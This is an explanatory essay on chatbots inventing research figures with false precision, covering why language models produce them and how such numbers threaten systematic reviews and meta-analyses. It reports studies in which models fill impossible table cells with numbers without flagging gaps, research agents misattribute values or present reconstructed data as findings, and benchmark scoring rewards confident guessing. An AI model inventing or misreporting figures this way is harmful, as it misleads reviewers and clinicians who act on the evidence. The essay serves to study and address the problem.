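# Invented research figures from chatbots: fictitious values, false precision and the risk to evidence synthesis

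## Research figures and what it means to invent one

An invented research figure is a number presented as a research result although no study or calculation produced it. Chatbots can generate such figures with decimal places and margins of error. The problem is most serious in evidence synthesis, which combines the results of many studies to answer one question, because guideline developers, policy makers and doctors act on the combined answer.

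In a constructed example, a user asks a chatbot how many patients respond to a certain drug, and the chatbot answers, "response rate 78.4% (95% CI 76.1 to 80.7) in 120 patients". These figures come from no trial or paper, but the answer looks like a line from the results section of a medical journal.

### What the line appears to report

*The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a guideline for reporting systematic reviews, defines a result as a point estimate, such as a proportion or a risk ratio, together with a measure of its precision, such as a confidence interval. The constructed line has that form. Its point estimate, 78.4%, is the share of patients who improved. This describes only one group, whereas an effect size measures how much a treatment changes an outcome and so needs a comparison. If 56% of patients on a placebo had improved, the risk ratio would be 78.4 divided by 56, or 1.4.

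A different group of 120 patients would have given a somewhat different percentage. The standard error measures this uncertainty. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the review organisation Cochrane's handbook, advise reporting every estimate with either a standard error or a confidence interval. Each can be calculated from the other. For a difference or a percentage, dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, so the standard error for the constructed line is 4.6 divided by 3.92, or about 1.2 percentage points.

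The "95%" in a confidence interval is easy to misread. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call this share the coverage. It describes the method's long-run performance, not any single interval, and it holds only if the assumptions about how the data were collected and analysed are sound. An invented interval has no data or method behind it, so its "95%" refers to nothing. Few readers will see the difference. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found that people at every level often mistook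 a confidence interval for a range that probably contains the true value.

A systematic review uses explicit methods to find the studies on a question and bring their findings together. Reviewers copy the numbers they need from each study report, which is called data extraction, and may then run a meta-analysis, which pools the results into one estimate. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes first expressing every study's result in the same form and then taking a weighted average, in which studies with smaller standard errors get more weight. The basic method needs only an estimate and its standard error from each study. The constructed line supplies both, and the calculation works the same way wherever they came from.

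### Why it passes for a measurement

People infer from a number how it was produced. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research showing that people take numerical estimates as a sign of measurement and calculation, and therefore of an expert speaker, and that they also treat the width of an interval as a cue to expertise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which volunteers judged people who gave more precise answers to be more confident, and preferred their advice.

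It is less clear whether precision has this effect when a number comes from a machine. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked people to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD player on sale at either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from the retailer, guesses were on average $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. The difference disappeared when people were told that a computer program had averaged the prices of several shops. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011) found that extra decimals made a risk estimate less believable. But both studies involved programs that plainly just calculate, whereas a chatbot converses. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most participants preferred a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage rather than a label like "high" or "low", and saw the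 percentage as more exact.

The decimals may matter less than the rest of the line. "In 120 patients" is a claim that somebody counted 120 patients, and a confidence interval comes from analysing data, so a reader who knows the conventions of medical papers has good reason to infer that there was a study. Plausibility doesn't help the reader tell whether a figure is right. In a test published by the Market Research Society, several chatbots answered a question about UK statistics with figures that were all within the expected range, but few were right and none were repeatable.

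### Recalling, reading and computing

A chatbot can come to state a figure in three ways, and the final text often gives no sign of which one it was.

The model may recall the figure, generating it from what it learned in training without consulting a document. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested recall of references, without web search, and found that between 10.2% and 98.4% were fabricated, depending on the model. The models mostly got the journal, year and first author right but invented the co-authors. Recall can thus mix true and invented details in one item, and a reader who is given a figure with such a reference has no source to check it against.

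Alternatively, the model reads the figure in a document supplied by the user or retrieved by a search. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2025 evaluation of cancer information, found hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content, in 39% of answers from a chatbot without documents, 18% with Google results and 2% with a curated cancer source. Those rates cover all kinds of false content, and newer models have since overtaken those tested, but the ordering makes sense because a model with the relevant text has less to fill in. However, an answer recalled from training can look like one read from a document. For *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, published in 2026, researchers gave four free chatbots the identifiers of five articles and asked which statistical software each article had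 used. For one article, a narrative review that used none, ChatGPT answered R 3.3.0 and SAS 9.3, and Gemini answered SPSS 25.0.

A model can also compute a figure from data, usually by writing and running code, and the result can be accurate. In *Large language models are comparable with commonly used statistical software*, also from 2026, ChatGPT-5.1 closely reproduced the pooled results of published orthopaedic meta-analyses from the study data. For one outcome, with seven studies, the published analysis and the chatbot both gave a mean difference of 0.85. But the accuracy of the result still depends on the inputs, and a research agent (a language model that searches, runs code and writes a report over many steps with little human direction) may recall one input, read another and compute with both.

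### Kinds of fault

In the plainest case, a model reports a value that exists nowhere. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave models small tables of made-up results and asked for a results section with five findings, two of which the tables could not support, such as a p-value or a 95% confidence interval. Without a checking step, GPT-5.2 supplied a number for 73% of these impossible requests and the older GPT-4o-mini for all of them. Neither model flagged any gap. The test had only three scenarios, and its prompts pressed the models to answer, but reviewers make the same kind of request when they ask a model to fill in every cell of an extraction table.

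A misattributed figure is a real number attached to the wrong study, group, outcome or time point. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 numerical results in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. They found that 53 lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files as something else, and only six had no source there. After they corrected for how they drew the sample, misattribution made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. One agent reported the standard deviation from a different run as its method's error. Another gave a "multiplier" of 1.57 that matched only a running time of 1.57 seconds. Both numbers were in the files, so searching for the number alone would not have caught either error.

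You need to check the source to tell a misplaced figure from an invented one. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's answer about an engineering paper. The answer put one set of differences at under 2% and another at up to 16%, but the paper gave a range of 1 to 14%. The chatbot misplaced the 16% figure if it appears elsewhere in the paper, and invented it otherwise.

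A calculated figure can also be misrepresented as a reported finding. Calculation itself is legitimate. Higgins and colleagues, for example, derive a standard error of 0.011 from a conference abstract that gives a risk difference of 0.03 and a p-value of 0.008. The abstract doesn't print the standard error, but anyone can repeat the calculation. The fault is hiding the calculation, and it is worse when the inputs are guesses. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was running a meta-analysis when its web tool warned that the tables in one source were unreadable images. The agent rebuilt the missing averages from fragments of text and an assumed baseline, pooled them, and reported a standardised effect of 0.29 with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.94. The evaluators treat the case as borderline because some inputs were genuine and the agent had called the step a "reconstruction",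 but the agent's main conclusion still rested on the invented data.

False precision means giving a number more decimal places, or a narrower interval, than the information behind it justifies. It can affect a figure that is otherwise correct, as when a paper reports that about three quarters of patients responded and the chatbot writes 75.0%. In the constructed line, the interval is far too narrow for 120 patients, and the line fails other statistical tests as well.

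### Unverifiable, false and fraudulent

A figure is unverifiable if nobody can trace it to a source that reports it, though it may still be true. Suppose a real trial of the drug, unknown to the chatbot's user, had found a response rate of 78.4%. The constructed line would then give the correct percentage by luck, but it would still be invented, because the trial played no part in producing it.

An untraced number is not necessarily false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that certifies a number only when the surrounding words also match the file it came from. In a fresh sample, human annotators could trace 19 of the 31 results the checker left uncertified. Even "not found" does not prove that a number was invented, since an agent may compute a value and never save it. Provenance settles whether a figure was invented, because it records the document the figure came from,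 the place in that document and any calculation applied.

Inventing a figure is fraud only if the person intends to deceive. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for studies on a brain region and receiving five references, three of them untraceable. Emsley then asked it about familiar, genuine studies, and some of the answers were plainly wrong. Emsley applies the US Office of Research Integrity's definitions, under which fabrication is making up data or results and falsification is manipulating, changing or omitting them, but concedes that "confabulation" fits better if one assumes no malicious intent. That term seems right for most of what later work has found. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, 52% of cases failed the criterion that the paper must match the code and 1% failed the one against hard-coded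 values, which looks more like careless record-keeping than a plan to deceive. Intent matters for judging people, since someone who publishes the constructed line knowing that no trial exists commits fraud and someone who believes it passes on an error, but the damage to a meta-analysis is the same in both cases.

### Three views on using model figures

One view is that research evidence should exclude any figure without a source, even one that happens to be right. Emsley gave an early and blunt version of this view in an editorial, asking why nobody had called for such a defective tool to be prohibited in research.

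A second view is that models can extract numbers from study reports they are given, as long as people check the numbers against the reports. Its supporters compare models with human extractors, who are slow and also make mistakes.

The third would allow a model's own numbers as estimates where no study has reported any, for instance as a starting assumption in planning a trial, as long as they are labelled to distinguish them from findings. These estimates would be judged on their accuracy, including whether the model's 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time.

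Much of the disagreement is about facts: how often current models invent figures on each route, how far one invented value can shift a pooled result, which checks catch it and how much effort they take, and whether a label stays with the number when other people copy it. Facts would not settle all of it, because someone who objects to missing provenance in itself would still exclude the constructed line if model figures turned out to be right nine times in ten.

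## Why language models state results that no study reported

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a few characters) that could come next. Software picks one token, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. If the model learned a particular result in training, the tokens that spell it will usually get high probabilities. The probabilities add up to one even if the model didn't learn the result, so the software still picks a token, and the text can end up with a number that no study reported.

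### Writing "78.4%" one piece at a time

The constructed answer quoted earlier gives a "response rate 78.4% (95% CI 76.1 to 80.7) in 120 patients". Some models write numbers one digit at a time, while others, such as Llama 3.1, have tokens that hold several digits. Suppose that after "response rate" a digit-by-digit model gives 7 a probability of 30%, then 8 a probability of 20%, a decimal point 90% and 4 a probability of 12%. Multiplying these made-up probabilities gives 0.65% for the whole number. Nearby values are also unlikely individually, but the model will write one of these numbers. It includes a decimal place because medical papers usually do.

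The model generates the interval next. It calculates its probabilities from all the preceding text, including the 78.4, which is why the limits are 2.3 points either side of that figure. The parts of an invented result can therefore be consistent with each other without any data behind them.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced a choice like this inside Qwen3-4B, a small model whose internals anyone can inspect. In one selected case, the model answered 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30. The researchers then raised the activity of a single neuron just before the answer, and the model wrote 15. Both answers began with the digit 1, and the edit had ended by then, so it affected the second digit through the model's stored internal state. On another prompt, the same edit shifted the probabilities but the answer stayed at 17. Every number in the range was a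 correct answer, and the digit changed without any change in the evidence for it. Huang and Liu leave open where the preference for 17 came from.

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so another run may give a different value. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

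Agreement between runs doesn't show that a number is real. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models from 18 families for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each answer. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, made the probabilities less even in all 15 families that allowed a before-and-after comparison. One tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when its reply was already started with "Answer:", so it would return the same arbitrary number every time.

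The numbers that models favor also depend on the task. Ansari's tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten, but *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, found that between 89% and 100% of the percentages models suggested without web search were multiples of five. The typical value depends on the kind of text, so a random number tends to look like 17 and a portfolio share like 25%. By the same logic, a trial result will tend to look like 78.4%.

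### Facts that appear once in the training text

Developers train a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it into an assistant, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument about each stage, and the pretraining argument is mathematical.

It compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a list of all plausible statements, some valid and some false, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. A test then draws half its items from the training text's distribution and half at random from the false statements. Any language model can sit this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of false statements. With V for the number of valid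 statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The proof covers two kinds of test error. The first is a false statement above the cut-off. Each one makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to the error rate on the test. The second is a valid statement below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of the model's probability there, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest must fall on false statements.

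Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It rewards the model for giving high probability to real text, and if the total probability above the cut-off were too high or too low, rescaling it would improve the score. A small δ is a weak form of calibration (the match between probabilities and frequencies). A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

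If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the error rate on the test approaches one half and the bound on writing errors approaches 100%. To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

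The full bound subtracts three terms from that share: δ, 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term is 12 percentage points with a million examples, which would cancel most of the 20%, but only half a point with a billion.

Controlled tests support the relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that false output rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved false output in some cases but made the model less well calibrated, a trade-off the theorem implies.

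Kalai and colleagues write about birthdays and obituaries, so applying the bound to research figures is an extrapolation. The main result of a famous trial appears in the abstract, news reports and later reviews, while the standard error of a secondary outcome may appear in only one table. If so, the bound predicts the most invention for the kind of number that reviewers have to extract.

But the bound also assumes that the right answers are random. Research results are partly predictable, so someone who knows how similar drugs perform can make a fair guess at a response rate. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, because the earlier theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In their version, some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability of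 being true between α and β. The ratio of true to false statements that a model writes from this group then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each candidate has a one-half probability of being true, the model writes one false statement for every new true one. They also trained models on data from materials science and genomics, and the models that had seen more facts exactly once made more correct new predictions.

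A model may get the rough size of a response rate right and the decimals wrong. Suppose it can narrow the answer to a range of ten percentage points. At one decimal place, about 100 values remain, and if nothing favours any of them, the model will write about 99 wrong values for each right one. Model figures might still serve as estimates if they are labelled as such, but this gives no reason to keep the decimal.

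Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Articles usually appear many times in training text, in reference lists and on web pages, so few should count as seen only once. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which introduced the bound, noted that it would not predict this problem. Yet the ten models tested in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the later journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If that is right, a model can also garble a trial result that appeared many times in its training text.

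### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 40% chance of getting a figure right, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing still has the higher expected score when the chance is only 1%.

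Now let each error cost 3 points, with abstaining still worth 0. The guess is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3, which is −1.4, and abstaining is better. In general, if an error costs L points, guessing pays only when the model is more than L/(1 + L) sure, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the journal version.)

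Of the ten influential benchmarks that the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only a little. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and mostly abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher when only correct answers count, but if each error lost a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

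Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four models that were at the frontier in early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for Gemini 3 Pro, because its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, even though its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

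In a further test, the prompts stated the marking scheme. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident and that common scores hide it. It is weaker evidence that the scores caused the overconfidence, because no model was retrained under different marking.

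Researchers also disagree about whether false answers are inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are. One of its proofs lists all possible models and constructs a set of right answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. Another argument, more relevant to research figures, is that a model of finite size has to compress what it learns, and arbitrary details such as dates and numerical constants don't compress well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says false answers are not inevitable because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

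Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. In the constructed proof, every output other than the right answer is a hallucination, including "I don't know". That definition is wrong for evidence synthesis, because a blank cell in an extraction table is a nuisance, whereas an invented value can enter the meta-analysis. The limits on memory do mean that a model can't know every result, but it doesn't have to state a result it doesn't know.

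### The pull towards small digits

Some work looks for the source of wrong numbers in the digits themselves. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When an answer was wrong, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small, and its distribution was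 close to Benford's law.

The researchers traced the bias toward the digit 1 to neurons in the models' last layers. In four models, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons most biased toward 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On one task, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Across four models and four tasks, the change corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of all answers.

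The intervention also made some correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. On the task of finding roots to the nearest whole number, it corrected 4.96% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B while accuracy fell by 0.80 points, so about 5.8% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. The neurons affect which digit the model writes, but they account for few of its mistakes. Shao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the skew in the training text causes the bias, which would take an experiment during training.

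Digit bias is a weak explanation for invented research results. The experiments cover arithmetic problems and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Benford's law would also make 78.4 an unusual choice, since only 5.8% of numbers should start with 7. Response rates range from 0 to 100% and cluster differently for different treatments, so the surrounding words probably matter far more than the general frequency of digits. At most, digit bias may influence the choice when the context leaves several digits about equally likely.

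### Components that favour answering or abstaining

A model can carry signs that a question has no answer and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The three question sets included general questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

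Before a model writes anything, it has a score for each possible first token. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the highest score for a token that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score for any other token. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one that it will abstain. These predictions were correct in 97.6% of cases. On average, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

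To find the components responsible, the team attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. Components whose gates resisted the pressure formed the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining sit in later ones and often act too late or too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

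Changing the strength of these components changed the models' behaviour as expected. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components did the opposite, cutting wrongful abstentions to 21.0% and raising wrongful answers to 41.8%. At extreme strengths, the answering components almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but the abstaining components did not stop wrongful answers even when amplified a thousandfold.

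Removing the answering components mostly made models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more. It switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. Adjusting the circuit is therefore not a simple way to make a model more cautious. A small additional network that used the circuit's activity as input worked better, raising the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and cutting wrongful abstentions to 12.7%.

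For research figures, the finding applies best when the model should give no number, for example when a user asks about a trial that never took place. It does not extend to a real trial whose result the model reports incorrectly, because Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. They repeated the main steps on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but not on the largest commercial systems.

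### What a document changes

If the model's input includes a trial report that contains the response rate, the model can copy the digits instead of relying on its training, even if the result appeared only once or never in the training text. This removes the main cause of error described in the statistical argument.

Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search fails to find the answer. In two of the three question sets in the circuit study, the models were likewise given text that lacked the necessary information, and they still answered some of the questions.

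In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) asked three versions of Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, to summarise financial texts. When a text contained no absolute figures, such as sums of money, though it might contain percentages, the original model invented a sum in 0.8% of cases, while the versions with extra training on financial material did so in 90% to 100%. Certain values, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts.

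Training the model on calculations did not reduce its inventions. Across all 240 test texts, the version trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing invented sums in 82.5% of summaries. Adding 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations raised this to 90.8%. A control version given the same amount of training, but only on financial writing, invented sums in 64.6%, though its rate was lower partly because it got stuck and repeated sentences. Li and Liu conclude that skill with numbers is separate from restraint in using them. These rates come from narrow training of one small model, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. The mechanism is still plausible for medicine, because results sections, like financial reports, nearly always contain numbers, and a model trained heavily on them may learn to supply numbers even when it has none to report.

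Larger systems show milder versions of the problem. In *One Size Fits None*, web search lowered the share of multiples of five in the GPT-5.4 models' advice from 89–97% to 63–69%, which reduced the tendency to give round numbers but did not eliminate it. Experts who reviewed scholarly question-answering systems for Martin-Boyle and colleagues also saw invented performance metrics that the source documents did not support. The riskiest cells in data extraction are therefore likely to be those for which the study reported no value.

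## The case for excluding any figure without a source

A model that has a trial report in its input may still fill a gap with an invented number. The strictest response is to exclude every figure from a review until somebody has traced it to a study that reports it. Supporters of this rule argue mainly from what makes a number evidence, so their case covers correct numbers too and doesn't require models to be usually wrong.

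### What a measurement adds

A trial result is evidence about a drug because the result depends on how well the drug works. Suppose the true response rate is either 78% or 60%, and 94 of the 120 patients in a trial respond. To see how strongly this favours 78%, divide the probability of that count under the first rate by its probability under the second:

(0.78/0.60)⁹⁴ × (0.22/0.40)²⁶ ≈ 9,000

Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Suppose a chatbot would have answered "78.4%" whichever rate was true. The likelihood ratio for its answer is then 1, so the answer gives no reason to prefer either rate, even if the true rate later turns out to be 78.4%.

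The ratio will rarely be exactly 1, because a model learns from reports on similar drugs and its guess may carry some information. Supporters of exclusion can accept this, because that information came from earlier studies. If the review already includes those studies, adding the guess counts them twice. If the reviewers left them out, perhaps because they tested a different drug or had serious flaws, adding the guess brings their results back in without anyone being able to see it. Either way, the phrase "in 120 patients" gives the figure the same weight as a real trial of that size.

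Before pooling results, reviewers also need the source to check who the patients were, how the researchers assigned them to treatments and whether two papers describe the same trial. Knowing the source also lets them drop a result if the journal retracts the paper. Some researchers already score models by whether they can trace the output to a source. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026), which tested AI at several stages of a review, counted any output as a hallucination if the team could not verify it in the papers or other reference material, so even a true figure from outside that material would have counted as an error.

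### Two early tests of ChatGPT

Emsley, the editor who asked why nobody had called for a ban, used ChatGPT in 2023 to help plan a study of how antipsychotic drugs change the brain, based on existing MRI scans. It gave sensible but predictable suggestions for the study design, and answered detailed questions about the statistical analysis with generalities and advice to consult a statistician. When Emsley asked which brain regions to examine, it unexpectedly suggested the thalamus and supplied the five supporting references. These looked good enough that Emsley began to see new possibilities for the analysis before looking any of them up. One was a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus, three were untraceable, and the identifiers led to unrelated papers. When Emsley asked it to correct one false reference, ChatGPT apologised and gave another false one, and a third attempt was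 no better.

The editorial does not describe a request for a numerical result, so its charge of "fabrications and falsifications" covers figures only by extension. Emsley does give a reason to extend it. False references get most of the attention because they are the easiest errors to detect, but ChatGPT also misreported what genuine papers contained. Anyone can search for a title, but a reader has to open a real paper to catch a wrong percentage credited to it. Models have improved since 2023 but still invent references, even though these are easier to check. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that 28.3% of 300 references produced by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 matched no publication.

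A few months before the editorial, Qureshi, Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and large language models "the answer"*, tried ChatGPT on a wider set of tasks. They judged its review question, eligibility criteria and title screening a usable starting point. Its search strategy for PubMed, the main database of medical papers, was unusable, partly because it contained invented subject terms that only someone trained in searching would have noticed. The code it wrote for a meta-analysis needed an expert to fix it. Its summary of three abstracts showed promise but contained errors, and the team could not verify the references that ChatGPT gave.

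Qureshi and colleagues only partly support the strict view. They deliberately left out data extraction, the task that matters most for figures, and they encouraged further testing, whereas Emsley wanted prohibition. Both tests were informal and used a chatbot that could not search the literature, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. Qureshi and colleagues' more lasting point is that a user needs expertise in the subject to catch the errors, which they note defeats the purpose of automating the work.

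### Whether readers can spot an invented figure

A blanket rule would be unnecessary if reviewers could recognise invented figures by looking and discard them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They built a system that searched scientific papers for relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now old model, with instructions to invent nothing. Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. The team used these comments to develop a list of error types, which included invented numerical data.

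Ten other scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. In two-hour sessions, they first read the answers and pointed out anything that seemed wrong, then worked through a 34-question checklist based on the error list. One scientist mentioned an invented number in the first part, and none did in the second.

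The published table counts experts who noticed a type of error, so this result is not a detection rate of one in ten. Nobody counted how many invented numbers the 120 answers contained, so the share that the experts missed is unknown. In the table, the number of experts who noticed invented citation details rose from one without the checklist to eight with it (the text names only five), so the experts had clearly been overlooking those. The checklist made no such difference for numbers, and the experts were already comparing numerical details closely with their papers. Perhaps there were few invented numbers to find. The team may also have classed some as "basic accuracy issues", a category that includes wrong values and that eight experts raised unprompted.

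The study is therefore good evidence that experts overlook false references, but weak evidence that they overlook false numbers. However, these experts had written the papers and could consult them during the session. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer about an unfamiliar trial has to judge the number on its own. People miss even invented references, which anyone can look up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 of them entered the scientific literature in 2025.

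The style of the text doesn't help much either. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), eight urologists read 60 abstracts, 45 of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They recognised 49.3% of the AI-written ones, about as many as they would have by chance. In an older test, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), reviewers recognised 68%. The urology abstracts all described real studies, so that experiment tested whether readers could identify AI writing, not false data. Still, it suggests that readers can't rely on artificial-sounding prose to spot an invented result.

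Experience only partly protects people from the errors of a system they have learned to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Reviewers might similarly come to rely on an extraction table in which most cells are right, although they can look up the correct number in the trial report, whereas a radiologist has to make a judgement.

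### How precision affects trust

Readers who can't check a figure may judge its accuracy by how many decimal places it has. This is reasonable with human estimates, since Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate and that people were more confident in them. A language model adds decimals because medical papers usually have them, so its precision is a much poorer guide to its accuracy.

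Precise numbers also influence people's later estimates. In the five studies of *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), people who started from a precise number moved less far from it than people who started from a rounded one. FORRT's record of replications lists one replication of this work, and it was successful.

Zhang and Schwarz found that the effect depends on whether the precision seems relevant. They told people that the basketball player LeBron James, fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. The average guess for the player in eighth place was 47.3% after the precise figure and 41.0% after the round one. For the player in 108th place, precision made no reliable difference. But in a follow-up, the two groups that had seen a figure guessed 32.5% and 34.0% for that player, while people who had seen no figure guessed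 42%. An invented number can therefore influence a reader's estimate even without a decimal place.

*The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016) reports five negotiation experiments with 1,320 people. Amateurs were influenced more by more precise opening offers, but experts took excessive precision as a sign of incompetence unless the person making the offer gave a rationale for it. A patient count and a confidence interval might serve as that rationale in a chatbot's answer, but the experiments did not involve chatbots.

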